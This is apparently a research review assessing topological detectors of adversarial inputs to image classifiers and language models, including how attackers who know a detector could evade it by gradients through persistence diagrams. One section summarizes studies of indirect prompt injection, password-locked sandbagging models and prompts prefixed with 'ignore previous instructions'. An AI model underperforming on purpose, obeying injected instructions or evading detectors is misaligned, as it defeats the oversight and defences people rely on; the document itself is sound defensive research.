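To detect PGD, Liu reduced the persistence images to five numbers and added artificial training examples, made by reflecting adversarial examples through the mean of the clean ones and rotating them at random. Liu acknowledges that this improvement requires some prior knowledge, so the 100% is weak evidence that the method would detect unfamiliar attacks. The test sets also seem to be small, since the two rates for the fast gradient sign method match 31 and 32 groups out of 36.

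The thesis also compares attacks with random noise. In all three fully connected layers of the CIFAR-10 network, attacks moved the H1 diagram farther from the clean one than noise did. On MNIST this was true of only one layer. In the next layer, noise moved the diagram by 0.158 and the attacks by 0.101 and 0.111. Liu concludes that attacks consistently have the larger effect in the last hidden layers, which is too strong given the MNIST results.

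Liu also argues that the detector approaches the best possible one as the amount of data grows. But the argument relies on a theorem about point clouds that grow in size, and the clouds here always have 25 points. More groups would help train the support vector machine but would not make any single diagram more accurate.

### Why a group is easier to judge

An AUC of 0.95 for groups of 25 is much less impressive than the same AUC for single inputs, because a group lets weak evidence accumulate. Suppose a detector gives each input a score, and the scores of clean and adversarial inputs follow two bell curves of width σ whose centers are Δ apart. The AUC for single inputs is

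Φ(Δ / (σ√2)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the detector averages the scores of n independent inputs of the same kind, the centers stay Δ apart but the width shrinks by a factor of √n. The AUC becomes

Φ(√n · Δ / (σ√2)).

Averaging scores over groups of n = 25 raises an AUC of 0.63 for single inputs to 0.95. Liu's detector doesn't average scores, so this only illustrates how much grouping can help. But it shows that a group AUC of 0.95 is possible even when the signal is too weak to be of much use for one image.

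The advantage depends on the inputs in a group being all adversarial or all clean. If only one of the 25 inputs is adversarial, the average moves by Δ/25 instead of Δ, and the AUC in the same example falls to 0.53. An attacker could cause this by mixing each adversarial input with ordinary traffic. When the detector flags a group, it doesn't identify which inputs are adversarial, so the defender has to reject all 25 or find another way to sort them.

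Group detection is still useful for a defender who wants to know whether a service is under attack or whether someone has tampered with a batch of data. Both cases involve many inputs, and a group detector can identify them even when the evidence from each input is weak.

### Image-text models

The models CLIP and BLIP turn images and texts into vectors in a shared space. To classify an image, they choose the class name whose vector best matches the image's vector. An attack alters the image so that it matches the wrong name. *Topological Signatures of Adversaries in Multimodal Alignments* (Vu, Zollicoffer and colleagues, 2025) treats the image vectors as one cloud and the text vectors as another, and measures how much the topology of the two clouds differs.

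Their main statistic uses total persistence, which adds up the lifetimes of all features of dimension i after raising them to a power α:

Persᵢ(X) = Σ (death − birth)^α.

The total-persistence loss sums the absolute difference in total persistence between the image and text clouds over dimensions: Σᵢ |Persᵢ(images) − Persᵢ(texts)|. Since the texts stay fixed during an attack, any change in the loss comes from the images.

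Vu and colleagues took clean images that an attack could make a model misclassify, and replaced them step by step with their adversarial versions, using a perturbation limit of 4/255. The loss rose steadily with the share of adversarial images in 58 of the 65 combinations of model, dataset and attack in their summary. Five of the seven exceptions involved the single-step fast gradient sign method.

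Vu and colleagues also compared the two diagrams with a multi-scale kernel. Its value rose in most of the CIFAR-10 experiments with CLIP but fell in all 25 of the ImageNet experiments with the same models. The kernel grows when the points of the two diagrams lie close together, so it measures similarity, although the paper calls it a loss. It also grows when the diagrams contain more long-lived features. These two effects can offset each other, which may explain the reversal. Whatever the cause, a defender couldn't know in advance whether a rise or a fall would indicate an attack.

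They suggest an explanation for total persistence. An attack has to change the best-matching class, but it doesn't have to place the image among the usual members of that class, so adversarial images should be more scattered. When α is 1, the total persistence of H0 is the length of the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of edges that connects all the points. In simulations with artificial clusters, more scattered points gave longer trees. This supports the claim that scatter increases total persistence, but the simulations assumed the scatter and didn't test whether adversarial images are more scattered.

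To detect attacks, Vu and colleagues added topological information to SAMMD, an existing two-sample test, which is a method for checking whether two sets of images could come from the same distribution. They computed the gradient of the topological loss with respect to each image's vector, which shows how that image contributes to the mismatch, and compared both the gradients and the vectors between sets. They used sets of 50 images for CIFAR-10 and 100 for ImageNet, with a target false alarm rate of 5%.

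On CIFAR-10, SAMMD already detected nearly all the adversarial sets, so topology could add little. Against PGD on ImageNet at 1/255, total persistence improved accuracy by 1.5% to 16.7%, depending on the model. At 4/255, it improved accuracy by 14.3% and 8.2% on two CLIP models, but not on two BLIP models, where SAMMD was already perfect. Each test had only 100 trials, so the smallest gains could be due to chance.

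A detector could judge one image at a time by adding it to a reference set of clean images, recomputing the diagram and examining the gradient. Vu and colleagues did this for 500 CIFAR-10 images, with a reference set of 1,000, and the gradients of clean and adversarial images had visibly different distributions. But they considered a separate filtration for each image too computationally demanding for their tests, so they processed whole sets together. Their reported detection rates therefore apply only to sets.

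### Thousands of prompts at once

*The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2025) studies two adversarial conditions in language models, indirect prompt injection and sandbagging. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in a text that the model retrieves while working for someone else. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance, and Fay and colleagues trained two models to answer badly unless the prompt contained a password. Neither condition involves a slight alteration that causes a misclassification, so "adversarial" has a different meaning for language models.

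They tested prompt injection on six open models from 2023 and 2024, with 3.8 billion to 70 billion parameters: two from the Phi-3 family, two from Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. The sandbagging experiments used Mistral 7B and the smaller Llama 3. In the main analysis, each point is the activation vector of a prompt's last token (a word or part of a word) in one layer. For every layer, they drew 64 random samples of 4,096 clean prompts and 64 of 4,096 adversarial ones, computed H0 and H1 for each sample, and summarized the result in 41 statistics, such as the average death value and the number of loops. After they removed largely redundant statistics, a logistic regression separated clean from injected samples perfectly in all six models.

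That result is for samples of 4,096 prompts. Under the same assumptions as before, averaging over that many inputs raises an AUC of 0.52 for single inputs to 0.999. The samples used for training and testing must also share many prompts, because 64 samples of 4,096 require 262,144 prompts for each condition and the whole test set contains only a little over 62,000.

For comparison, Fay and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the activations of single prompts to Mistral 7B. The best, linear discriminant analysis, was 99.5% accurate in the first layer and 100% in the four later layers they tested. They write that the topological statistics generally did better than the linear methods, but those statistics were computed on samples of thousands of prompts rather than on single prompts. The linear classifier is therefore the more relevant result for someone who wants to block a particular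 prompt. Fay and colleagues present topology mainly as a way to describe how the activations differ, not as a replacement for linear classifiers.

### One prompt at a time

Fay and colleagues' second analysis produces a diagram for each prompt. It plots each neuron as a point whose coordinates are its activations in an earlier and a later layer of the model. Activations in consecutive layers are usually similar, so most points lie near the diagonal line where the coordinates are equal. Neurons whose activations change a lot lie away from the line and can form loops.

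On Mistral 7B, Fay and colleagues compared 1,000 clean prompts with 1,000 adversarial ones, using the total lifetime of the loops. The clouds for clean prompts started out more complex and became simpler in deeper layers, while those for adversarial prompts started out simpler and became more complex. The two diverged strongly around layer 12. The difference disappeared when they shuffled the neurons in one layer, so it depends on which neuron in one layer corresponds to which in the next. The difference was also much weaker for layers ten apart. These results compare averages, which don't show whether the values for individual prompts overlap little enough for a detector to work.

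Another way to build a graph for a single text is to use a transformer's attention weights. In a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, each attention head calculates how much every token should draw on every other token. These weights are never negative, and each token's weights sum to 1. *Betti numbers of attention graphs is all you really need* (2022) builds graphs from BERT, an early transformer, with tokens as vertices and attention weights as edge weights, and classifies texts by counting components and loops. Attention weights already change with the input, so this method doesn't need to multiply trained weights by activations.

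The graphs are also small. A 13-token sentence has 78 pairs of tokens, compared with millions of edges in the activation graph of a small image classifier. But BERT has 144 attention heads, so it produces 144 graphs per sentence, and these graphs leave out the parts of the network that process each token separately.

Perez and Reinauer (2022), in *The Topological BERT*, trained a classifier on these graphs and tested it on adversarial text. They symmetrized the attention weights, added the strongest connections first, and gave persistence images of H0 and H1 from all the heads to a convolutional network. To make the adversarial text, they used a program that replaces words in a film review until BERT misjudges whether the review is positive. One attack changed "charming" to "cutie" and "affecting" to "afflicts". Many of the altered reviews no longer made much sense, so the changes were noticeable.

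Of 89 attacks that fooled BERT, 46 left the topological classifier's answer unchanged, even though its graphs came from BERT. When the classifier used only three of the 144 attention heads, 52 did. The persistence images did change, sometimes considerably, so the stability theorem doesn't explain the result. The attacker had not tried to fool the topological classifier, so these were in effect transferred attacks, and some would probably have failed against any second classifier.

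Perez and Reinauer built a classifier and left training a detector to future work, but we can use their results to calculate how well a simple detector would have done if it flagged every review on which BERT and the topological classifier disagreed. Before the attacks, BERT classified all 89 reviews correctly and the topological classifier got 83 right, so the detector would have flagged 6 clean reviews, or 7%. After the attacks, BERT was wrong on all 89 and the topological classifier was right on 40, so the detector would have caught 45% of the attacked reviews. That is better than chance but weak, and the sample is small, although the result is for single inputs.

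More recently, Tsai, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) studied prompts that try to steer a model. In *The Shape of Vulnerability*, they built attention graphs for small transformers, including BERT, RoBERTa and CodeBERT. They made adversarial prompts by prefixing ordinary ones with text such as a warning that high performance may lead to compliance reviews, or an instruction to ignore previous instructions. Using 20 to 50 prompts per condition, they found that loops generally had shorter lifetimes in the adversarial prompts' graphs than in the ordinary prompts' graphs.

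Each of these graphs comes from one prompt, but Tsai and colleagues compared the conditions as groups and didn't train a detector. It is unclear whether they measured the effect of an attack. BERT doesn't write answers, so a prefix can't make it underperform on a request, and the sample outputs in the paper are illustrations, not outputs from the models. The sandbagging prefix makes a prompt longer, which changes the attention graph whatever the prefix means. A harmless prefix of the same length would be a better control. Their code-injection experiment comes closer to having such a control, because its example of a safe prompt also has a prefix.

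### Whether the topology changes in the same direction

Fay and colleagues found that adversarial prompts were farther apart than clean ones in all six models, which shows up as later deaths in H0. Loops were fewer in five models and lasted longer in all six, apart from reversals in the last layer they examined for two of the models. They call this pattern "topological compression", although the points spread out. Tsai and colleagues use the same name for their own result, but their loops had shorter lifetimes, and in their sandbagging experiment the adversarial prompts had more loops at the peak. The shared name overstates how similar the two results are, but they don't directly contradict each other, because the first concerns distances between prompts and the second concerns attention between tokens.

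The studies of groups agree better. Liu also found longer-lived loops in clouds of adversarial activations, and Vu and colleagues found that total persistence rose, as expected if adversarial images are more scattered. The agreement is only partial because H0 hardly changed as the attacks in Liu's experiments grew stronger, while the H1 distance between clean and adversarial groups rose from 0.088 to 0.35.

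For single images, Goibert and colleagues describe clean activation graphs as concentrated around a few "highway edges" and adversarial ones as more diffuse. This diffuseness is a different property from the scatter in the studies of groups, which describes how activation vectors are spread across inputs. If every adversarial input spread its activity over the same large set of weak connections, each activation graph would be diffuse, yet the activation vectors would be nearly identical and their cloud compact. Finding scattered points in a language model therefore doesn't confirm what Goibert and colleagues found in image classifiers. A direct test would be to build activation graphs for single prompts and check whether the adversarial ones are more diffuse than the clean ones.

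## How much of the signal is topological

Persistent homology is the last and most elaborate step in these detectors. The earlier steps, which run the network, multiply activations by weights and select edges, may be enough to separate adversarial inputs from clean ones. To find out what homology adds, one can compare the detector's accuracy with that of a detector that uses a simpler measurement of the same graph.

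### Raw edge weights and point counts

Goibert and colleagues made two comparisons of this kind. The first skips the persistence diagram and puts the weights of the selected edges into one vector. An SVM then compares inputs by the Euclidean distance between their vectors. On the two LeNets this detector was competitive with LID and Mahalanobis, but fell behind on harder tasks. Goibert and colleagues conclude that the under-optimized edges carry useful information, and that the diagram's structural information is what works on harder tasks.

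The comparison favors the diagrams somewhat, because Goibert and colleagues tuned the fraction of edges for the diagrams and reused it for the raw weights. A bigger problem is that the two detectors differ in more than topology. The trained weights are fixed and ReLU activations are never negative, so the squared distance between two vectors of edge weights is

Σ cᵤ (hᵤ − h′ᵤ)²,

where hᵤ and h′ᵤ are the activations of neuron u for the two inputs, and cᵤ is the sum of the squared weights of the selected connections out of u. This is a distance between activations in which some neurons count more than others. A cat and a truck activate different neurons, so two clean images can be far apart. A persistence diagram doesn't record which neuron produced which point, so the same two images can have similar diagrams. That helps a detector that learns only from clean inputs.

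But a plain sorted list of edge weights also ignores which neuron is which, and computing it doesn't require homology. Goibert and colleagues don't report testing such a list, so their comparison can't separate the benefit of connectivity from the benefit of sorting.

The paper's second comparison reduces the diagram to one number, either the count of all its points or the count of components that never merge. An SVM that used only this count did as well as the full diagram in the two simplest settings, presumably the two LeNets, but did worse on the CIFAR-10 ResNet.

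The second count, of components that never merge, is the number of separate pieces in the finished graph. The detector uses the same list of edges for every input, so if it leaves out edges of weight zero, this count can change only when activations become exactly zero or stop being zero. On MNIST, an attack can easily cause that without doing anything interesting inside the network.

### Black backgrounds

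In the first version of their 2019 paper, Gebhart and Schrater measured the subgraphs of 2,000 MNIST test images and of adversarial inputs made from them. They combined all the components of an input's graph, whatever their lifetimes, into one subgraph and counted its vertices. They also computed the mean eigenvalue of the subgraph's Laplacian, a matrix that describes how the vertices connect. As a comparison, they added Gaussian noise to each image until the network misclassified it. These are the averages for a network with one convolutional layer and ReLU activations:

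| Inputs | Vertices | Standard deviation | Mean eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1,825 | 386 | 0.82 |
| L-BFGS (an early optimization attack) | 3,285 | 193 | 0.48 |
| PGD | 3,433 | 115 | 0.46 |
| C&W | 3,724 | 0 | 0.39 |
| Gaussian noise | 3,387 | 20 | 0.85 |

All three attacks greatly enlarge the subgraph, but so does noise. A detector that used only size could hardly tell PGD from noise.

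The C&W row is odd, because all 2,000 subgraphs have 3,724 vertices. The network has 784 input pixels, 2,880 convolutional outputs, 50 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, which add up to 3,724, so every C&W subgraph contains the whole network. The same happens in a fully connected network without ReLU, where all the C&W subgraphs have 784 + 256 + 50 + 10 = 1,100 vertices.

A likely explanation, which Gebhart and Schrater don't discuss, is that the background of a clean MNIST image is exactly zero. A black pixel has only edges of weight zero, so it drops out of the graph. In a convolutional layer, a neuron whose inputs are all black pixels can drop out too. If an attack makes those pixels even slightly brighter, they all return to the graph. C&W brightens every black pixel, because it writes each pixel value as (tanh(w) + 1)/2, which is always above zero.

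The numbers for the fully connected network support this explanation. Its 316 hidden and output neurons connect to every pixel, so they belong to every subgraph. Clean subgraphs have 457 vertices on average, which leaves 141 pixels, close to the 150 or so nonblack pixels in a typical MNIST digit. Gaussian noise pushes roughly half of the 643 background pixels above zero and the rest below, where clipping makes them black again. There should then be 141 + 643/2, or about 460, nonblack pixels. The published average of 765 vertices with noise implies 449.

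The explanation doesn't account for the whole table. A sigmoid version of the convolutional network supposedly has the same layer sizes, but its C&W subgraphs all have 2,167 vertices. That total would fit a convolution with 1,323 outputs, such as one with three 8-by-8 kernels. For a network with two convolutional layers, the adversarial subgraphs average up to 6,824 vertices, although the layer sizes in the text add up to only 4,230 neurons. Either the text describes the wrong networks or the program counted some vertices more than once.

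Carlini and Wagner found a similar artifact when they traced the success of an earlier MNIST detector to the borders of the images, where clean pixels are almost always zero.

Black backgrounds should matter less for the four detection rules from 2017, because a nearly black pixel has edges of very low weight and those rules use only the heaviest 1% of edges. But Gebhart and Schrater treated edges of weight zero as absent. If the program took 1% of the remaining edges, a brighter background would still increase the number it kept. About 150 nonblack pixels give the first layer up to 120,000 edges, of which 1% is 1,200. With no black pixels, the layer has about 575,000 edges, of which 1% is about 5,750. Edge counting, the most accurate rule, would be the most affected.

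Black backgrounds can't easily explain why Gebhart and colleagues also found larger subgraphs for most adversarial inputs on CIFAR-10, since few pixels in color photographs are exactly zero. The explanation also doesn't apply directly to Goibert and colleagues' ResNet results, since those graphs leave out the input pixels. But it could explain much of the success of point counts on the LeNets, if those networks received black pixels as zeros.

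### What the eigenvalues measure

The mean eigenvalue looks more promising than size because it falls under attack but stays about the same under noise. Gebhart and Schrater expected it to fall. They attribute adversarial inputs to "holes" that fragment the activation graph, and they think a highly fragmented graph has many small eigenvalues.

But the mean eigenvalue doesn't measure fragmentation. The diagonal of the Laplacian lists the total edge weight at each vertex, and the eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal. Each edge adds its weight at both ends, so

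mean eigenvalue = 2 × (total edge weight) / (number of vertices).

Rewiring the graph would leave this number unchanged as long as it kept the same vertices and edge weights.

The formula also gives the approximate total edge weight, which is half the mean eigenvalue times the number of vertices. For the convolutional ReLU network, this is 748 for clean inputs, 788 for L-BFGS, 790 for PGD and 726 for C&W, so the attacks hardly change the total. The mean eigenvalue falls because nearly the same weight is divided among about twice as many vertices, and black pixels can explain the extra vertices.

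Gaussian noise raises the total to 1,440, almost twice the clean value. Undirected noise must be much stronger than an attack to make the network err, so it adds a lot of activation. In all five networks in the table, the attacks leave the total within 10% of its clean value, while noise raises it by 30% to 97%. The mean eigenvalue therefore separates attacks from noise mainly by the strength of the perturbation.

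Gebhart and colleagues' later version lists only C&W and PGD among its attacks, without the noise comparison.

### Shuffled weights

A more systematic test of topological measures comes from research on trained weights. Rieck and colleagues had proposed neural persistence, which summarizes the H0 diagram of one layer as a single number. After dividing all weights by the largest, it is

(1 + Σ (1 − w)ᵖ)^(1/p),

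where the sum covers the edges of the layer's maximum spanning tree. Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence*, asked what this number responds to. They proved upper and lower bounds that depend mostly on the heaviest edge at each neuron. This suggested that two properties matter most: the variance of the weights, and whether the large weights cluster at a few neurons.

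To test for clustering, Girrbach and colleagues randomly rearranged the weights within each layer, which keeps their variance but destroys any pattern in how neurons connect. They used fully connected networks with two to four layers, trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and EMNIST (handwritten letters and digits). Shuffling made a statistically significant difference to the first layer's neural persistence in 60 of 72 configurations, but to later layers' in none of 144 tests. For those later layers, neural persistence was roughly a measure of variance. Rieck and colleagues had used neural persistence to decide when to stop training, and Girrbach and colleagues found that variance worked about as well.

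This result doesn't transfer directly to detection. The variance of the trained weights is the same for every input, so it can't distinguish a clean input from an adversarial one. Also, in an activation graph, unlike in a weight graph, all the edges out of a neuron share its activation, so heavy edges cluster at the most active neurons. Shuffling the edges would destroy this clustering and probably change the diagram, even in later layers.

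The role of each neuron's heaviest edge does carry over, and it has a striking consequence for detectors that treat each layer separately, as Lacombe and colleagues' does. A neuron's heaviest edge always belongs to the maximum spanning tree. If a layer connects n neurons to m others, the tree has n + m − 1 edges, and n of them are the heaviest edges out of the n source neurons. Each of these weighs

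|hᵤ| × (the largest absolute weight out of u),

which is the neuron's activation times a constant. The large fully connected layer in the 2017 network has 25,088 source neurons and 1,024 targets, so 96% of the tree's weights are simply rescaled activations. In the last layer, with 1,024 sources and 10 targets, the figure is 99%. If all neurons are present from the start, the H0 diagram of such a layer is little more than a sorted list of activations.

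Goibert and colleagues compute their diagrams over several layers at once and set each birth by a neuron's first edge. The calculation in its current form doesn't apply to those diagrams, and connectivity may well matter more in them.

### Detectors without homology

Two other lines of work use the same products of weights and activations but drop the homology. *MAGDiff* (Arnal, Hensel and colleagues, 2023) aims to detect when the inputs as a whole have changed, for example because a camera has deteriorated. It treats the activation graph of one layer as a matrix, keeps the signs, and measures the distance to the average matrix of each class. By the same algebra as before, this is a weighted distance between activations. The team includes Lacombe and others who had worked on the topological score.

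Girrbach and colleagues compared this method with Lacombe and colleagues' score, with the network's output probabilities, and with their own topological method, deep graph persistence. Their method builds one diagram from the strongest paths between input pixels and outputs. It also subtracts each layer's mean and divides by its standard deviation. The table gives the percentage of tests that detected added Gaussian noise in groups of 100 images:

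| Images | Output probabilities | Lacombe and colleagues | MAGDiff | Deep graph persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 18.9 | 31.3 | 38.5 | 50.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 43.1 | 16.1 | 32.8 | 40.7 |
| MNIST | 65.0 | 37.2 | 51.3 | 79.2 |

Across four kinds of corruption and three datasets, MAGDiff did better than Lacombe and colleagues' score in 9 of 12 cases at this group size. Deep graph persistence was the best of the four methods in 8 of them. This is some evidence that topology can help when a diagram covers the whole network. But rescaling the layers alone also raised the older topological score's detection rate on MNIST from 37% to 75%. The corruptions were not attacks, and deep graph persistence did worse than the other methods on subtler changes such as rotation.

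*Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction* (Qiu, Leng and colleagues, 2019) describes a detector for adversarial inputs that traces paths through the network. It starts at the predicted class's neuron, keeps the smallest set of incoming edges that supplies at least half of that neuron's value, and repeats this for each source neuron back to the first layer. A class path is the union of these paths over the training images of a class. An input looks suspicious if few of the edges on its own path lie on the class path of its predicted class. This resembles the node-matching rules of 2017, but it selects edges by their contribution to the answer instead of by lifetime.

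The detector handled much larger networks than the topological detectors did. Its AUC was between 0.92 and 0.95 on a LeNet for MNIST. On ImageNet it was mostly 0.85 to 0.86 for AlexNet and 0.88 to 0.89 for the 50-layer ResNet. Extracting a full path from the ResNet took 68 seconds per image, but extracting a partial path from the last layers took 0.83 seconds. On AlexNet, using three layers was nearly as accurate as using the full path.

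These AUCs aren't comparable with Goibert and colleagues' main results, because Qiu and colleagues used 10% of their adversarial examples to fit the detector. Their detector also traces a second path from the runner-up class, which for an adversarial input is often the original, correct class, so it uses information that has little to do with the shape of a path. Still, a detector can clearly work on the graph of a single input without homology.

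### What an alarm is worth

In the 2017 test, edge counting caught 97.8% of the low-confidence C&W inputs and flagged 4% of the clean images. If 1 input in 1,000 were adversarial, edge counting would raise about 41 false alarms for every attack it caught, so only about 2.4% of its alarms would be correct. If 1 input in 100 were adversarial, about 20% of its alarms would be correct.

Half of the alarms would be correct at the lower attack rate only if the false positive rate fell from 4% to about 0.1%. Demonstrating that rate would take about 3,000 clean images with no false alarms, and the 2017 test was too small for that.

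This is also why the comparison with noise matters. A detector that responds to backgrounds that aren't quite black will flag a harmless but noisy scan as readily as an attack. If just 1% of clean inputs were like that, they would produce about ten false alarms for every adversarial input, and none of these would show up in a test on unaltered MNIST images.

### Controls that would settle the question

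The black-background explanation is the easiest to check. One could round every adversarial image to the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image file and keep only the images that still fool the network. Gebhart and Schrater state a PGD limit of 0.001 for their 2019 experiments, which is about a quarter of one level, so rounding would erase a change that small. A detector that counts nonblack pixels would also be a useful baseline. If it matched the topological detector on MNIST, the MNIST results would provide no evidence for topology.

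To isolate the effect of connectivity, one could shuffle the edge weights within each layer of every input's graph, recompute the diagrams and retrain the SVM. If the AUC stayed the same, the detector would depend only on the distribution of edge weights. A fall in the AUC would be harder to interpret, because the shuffle also separates edges that share a neuron's activation. To avoid this problem, one could instead shuffle the trained weights once, use the shuffled weights only to build the graphs, and take the activations from the real network. If the AUC stayed the same, the detector wouldn't depend on how training had connected the neurons.

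The evaluation should also control for confidence. Few clean MNIST images lie as close to the decision boundary as C&W inputs at κ = 0, so any detector that flags uncertain predictions would do well. Edge counting also worked at κ = 20, so low confidence can't be its only signal, but those inputs were more distorted. A fairer test would pair each adversarial input with a clean one that has the same predicted class and a similar gap between its two largest logits. The AUC of that gap alone should appear alongside the detector's.

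The last control is random noise with the same L2 norm as each adversarial perturbation, which would rarely change the label. Gebhart and Schrater increased their noise until the network failed, which made it much stronger than the attacks. If a detector flagged inputs with the matched noise as often as adversarial ones, it would be detecting perturbation in general.

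## Whether an attacker who knows the detector can evade it

Neither of the two papers that propose a topological detector for adversarial images reports an adaptive attack. Gebhart and Schrater used C&W in its standard form. Goibert and colleagues used PGD, C&W, the Boundary attack and transferred attacks, but they aimed each attack at a network without a detector and applied the detector only to the finished inputs. The 2019 subgraph study by Gebhart, Schrater and Hylton lists only C&W and PGD.

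Omitting a test against adaptive attacks was normal in 2017 but more unusual in 2022. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of new defenses tested against such attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Without such a test, the evidence is indirect, but the mathematics of the detectors and how similar ones have fared against attacks both suggest that an informed attacker would probably succeed.

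### The case for resistance

Gebhart and Schrater could not envision a damaging white-box attack, because their rules use information from the whole network. Standard attacks manipulate the output scores, and an attacker who also had to control the structures in every layer would seem to have a much harder job. But Gebhart and Schrater also note that attackers can adapt the C&W attack to other detectors by changing its loss function.

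The weakness in this argument is that the detector's score is still a function of the pixels. The attacker only has to bring that score back below its threshold, without restoring every activation to its clean value. Edge counting, the most accurate of the four rules, compares a single number with a threshold, while an attacker on MNIST can adjust 784 pixels.

Goibert and colleagues rely on experiments instead. They conclude from the Boundary results that their detector does not depend on gradient masking, which occurs when a defense makes gradients useless without removing the adversarial inputs. Gradient-based attacks then fail, so the defense looks stronger than it is. An attack that needs no gradients can reveal the masking by succeeding where PGD fails.

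The Boundary results show that the detector recognizes more than a trace left by gradient methods. But the attack queried only the classifier, so it had no information about which inputs the detector would reject and no way to avoid them deliberately. To reveal masking in the detector, it would have had to query the classifier and detector as one system. Goibert and colleagues draw the same conclusion for LID and Mahalanobis, and a simplified Mahalanobis detector later had an AUC of 0.006 under direct attack, so a detector can evidently pass this check and still fail completely.

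The transferred attacks have the same limitation and are also weak. Tramèr and colleagues write that even the best ones typically succeed less than half the time, and that a substitute with the same architecture may still have quite different internal representations of images. Goibert and colleagues saved the inputs that fooled their substitute networks, so some may not have fooled the target.

Goibert and colleagues' most interesting evidence comes from adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial inputs as well as clean ones. They argue that any input that still fools such a network must be unusual, so a detector that catches it should generalize well. Against PGD, the topological detector did almost as well on these networks as on ordinary ones, while LID and Mahalanobis did worse. But PGD was still searching only for a wrong label, and an input that fools a tougher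 classifier isn't necessarily better at evading a detector.

### A gradient through the diagram

To fool both the classifier and the detector, an attacker would like to know how each pixel affects the detector's score. Persistent homology does not prevent this, even though it involves sorting edges and merging components, because every birth and death in the diagram is the weight of one particular edge. If all the weights are different and nonzero, a small enough change in the input leaves their order intact. The same edges then merge the same components, and each value in the diagram changes by the same amount as the weight of its edge.

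The clean input (1, 2) in the eight-edge network has the points (3, 0.4) and (2.5, 2). The death value 2 is the weight of x₂ → a, which is |−x₂|. Near x₂ = 2 this equals x₂, so its derivative is 1 with respect to x₂ and 0 with respect to x₁. The other three values work the same way:

| Value | Edge | Formula near (1, 2) | Derivative in x₁ | Derivative in x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth 3 | x₁ → a | 3x₁ | 3 | 0 |
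| Birth 2.5 | x₂ → b | 1.25x₂ | 0 | 1.25 |
| Death 2 | x₂ → a | x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| Death 0.4 | a → q | 0.4(3x₁ − x₂) | 1.2 | −0.4 |

For the adversarial input (0.9, 2.2), these formulas give 2.7, 2.75, 2.2 and 0.2, which are the four numbers in its diagram. Only the pairing is different, because x₂ → b now enters before x₁ → a and so starts the older component. The two births are equal when the order switches, so the diagram changes continuously there, but its derivative jumps. ReLU has the same kind of corner at zero, and gradient attacks routinely work despite it.

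In a deeper network, an edge out of a ReLU neuron has weight |w|h, where h is the neuron's activation. The derivative of this weight is |w| times the derivative of h, which ordinary backpropagation computes. *PHINN* (Yusuf, Takahashi and Bhaduri, 2026), a company preprint on generating synthetic time series, states the related result that its smoothed loss for comparing the persistent homology of two series has well-defined gradients almost everywhere.

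The remaining steps of the 2022 detector don't block gradients either. The sliced Wasserstein distance sorts projected values and adds up absolute differences, so it is differentiable except at ties. The exponential and the weighted sum in the SVM are smooth.

The exponential can still cause numerical problems. At a distance of 40σ² from a stored diagram, the similarity is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ and its gradient is similarly small. A naive attack therefore fails, but the detector is no safer, because an attacker can still use the underlying distance to find which direction to move.

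Gebhart and Schrater also found that the distance between diagrams changed nearly continuously as they moved in a straight line from one image to another. Such gradual change makes an attacker's search easier.

A gradient gives the attacker a direction to move in, but there may be no successful input in that direction. In the small network, several nearby inputs get the wrong label q. The bottleneck distance from the clean diagram is 0.29 for (1, 2.35), 0.25 for (0.9, 2.2) and 0.20 for (0.94, 2.16), and no nearby input with that label gets below about 0.19. A detector with an alarm threshold of 0.15 would therefore catch them all. If clean inputs varied so much that the threshold had to be 0.22, the detector would miss (0.94, 2.16).

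An attacker can adjust far more than two numbers in a real image. The 2022 detector also does not use the predicted label, so an adversarial input passes if its diagram resembles those of clean images from any class, including its original class. Gebhart and Schrater's altered image of a 1 had a diagram much like the original's. If the same holds for diagrams of under-optimized edges, an attacker would start closer to evading the detector.

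### Topo-ADV

Attacks have already used gradients of persistent homology, though for a different purpose. *TOPO-ADV* (Nampoothiry, Venkatapuram and colleagues, 2026) attacks classifiers of 3D point clouds, which represent an object such as an airplane as a set of points on its surface. The attack computes the cloud's persistent homology and uses a small neural network to turn each persistence diagram into a vector. It then moves the points to cause a wrong label and change the diagram while keeping the shape natural-looking.

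On ModelNet40, a collection of computer-designed objects in 40 classes, Topo-ADV fooled the classifier PointNet 99.86% of the time. The attack took about eight seconds per object on a laptop, with up to 300 steps per attempt. An attacker can therefore differentiate persistent homology repeatedly in a practical amount of time, at least for small inputs.

The Topo-ADV experiment doesn't show that anyone can evade an activation-graph detector. Topo-ADV measures the shape of the input, not the network's activations, and the experiment included no detector. The attack also pushes the persistence diagram away from the clean one, whereas an evasive attack has to keep the two similar. The topological goal wasn't needed to cause misclassification. When Nampoothiry and colleagues kept only the misclassification goal, the attack succeeded 99.19% of the time. Adding the topological goal back, without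 the constraints on appearance, gave 99.09%.

### Counting and selecting edges

The 2017 rules are less smooth than the 2022 detector because they select the heaviest edges separately for each input, which can make the persistence diagram change abruptly.

Edge counting adds a second obstacle, because its derivative is zero almost everywhere and so gives an attacker no direction in which to change the input. The number of edges stays constant as the input changes slightly, then jumps when a component's lifetime crosses the threshold λ. Maximum node matching poses the same obstacle, because it depends on which neurons belong to the persistent subgraph and which class scores highest. But the lifetimes used by both rules change smoothly between swaps, and they indicate how close each component is to entering or leaving the subgraph.

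Athalye, Carlini and Wagner called such obstacles obfuscated gradients and warned that they create a false sense of security. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three kinds. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for example because a step has no derivative. Edge counting would fall under this kind. Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the defense, and exploding or vanishing gradients often come from running a network many times in a row. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), the team developed an attack technique for each kind and circumvented seven of nine defenses accepted at one machine learning conference that year.

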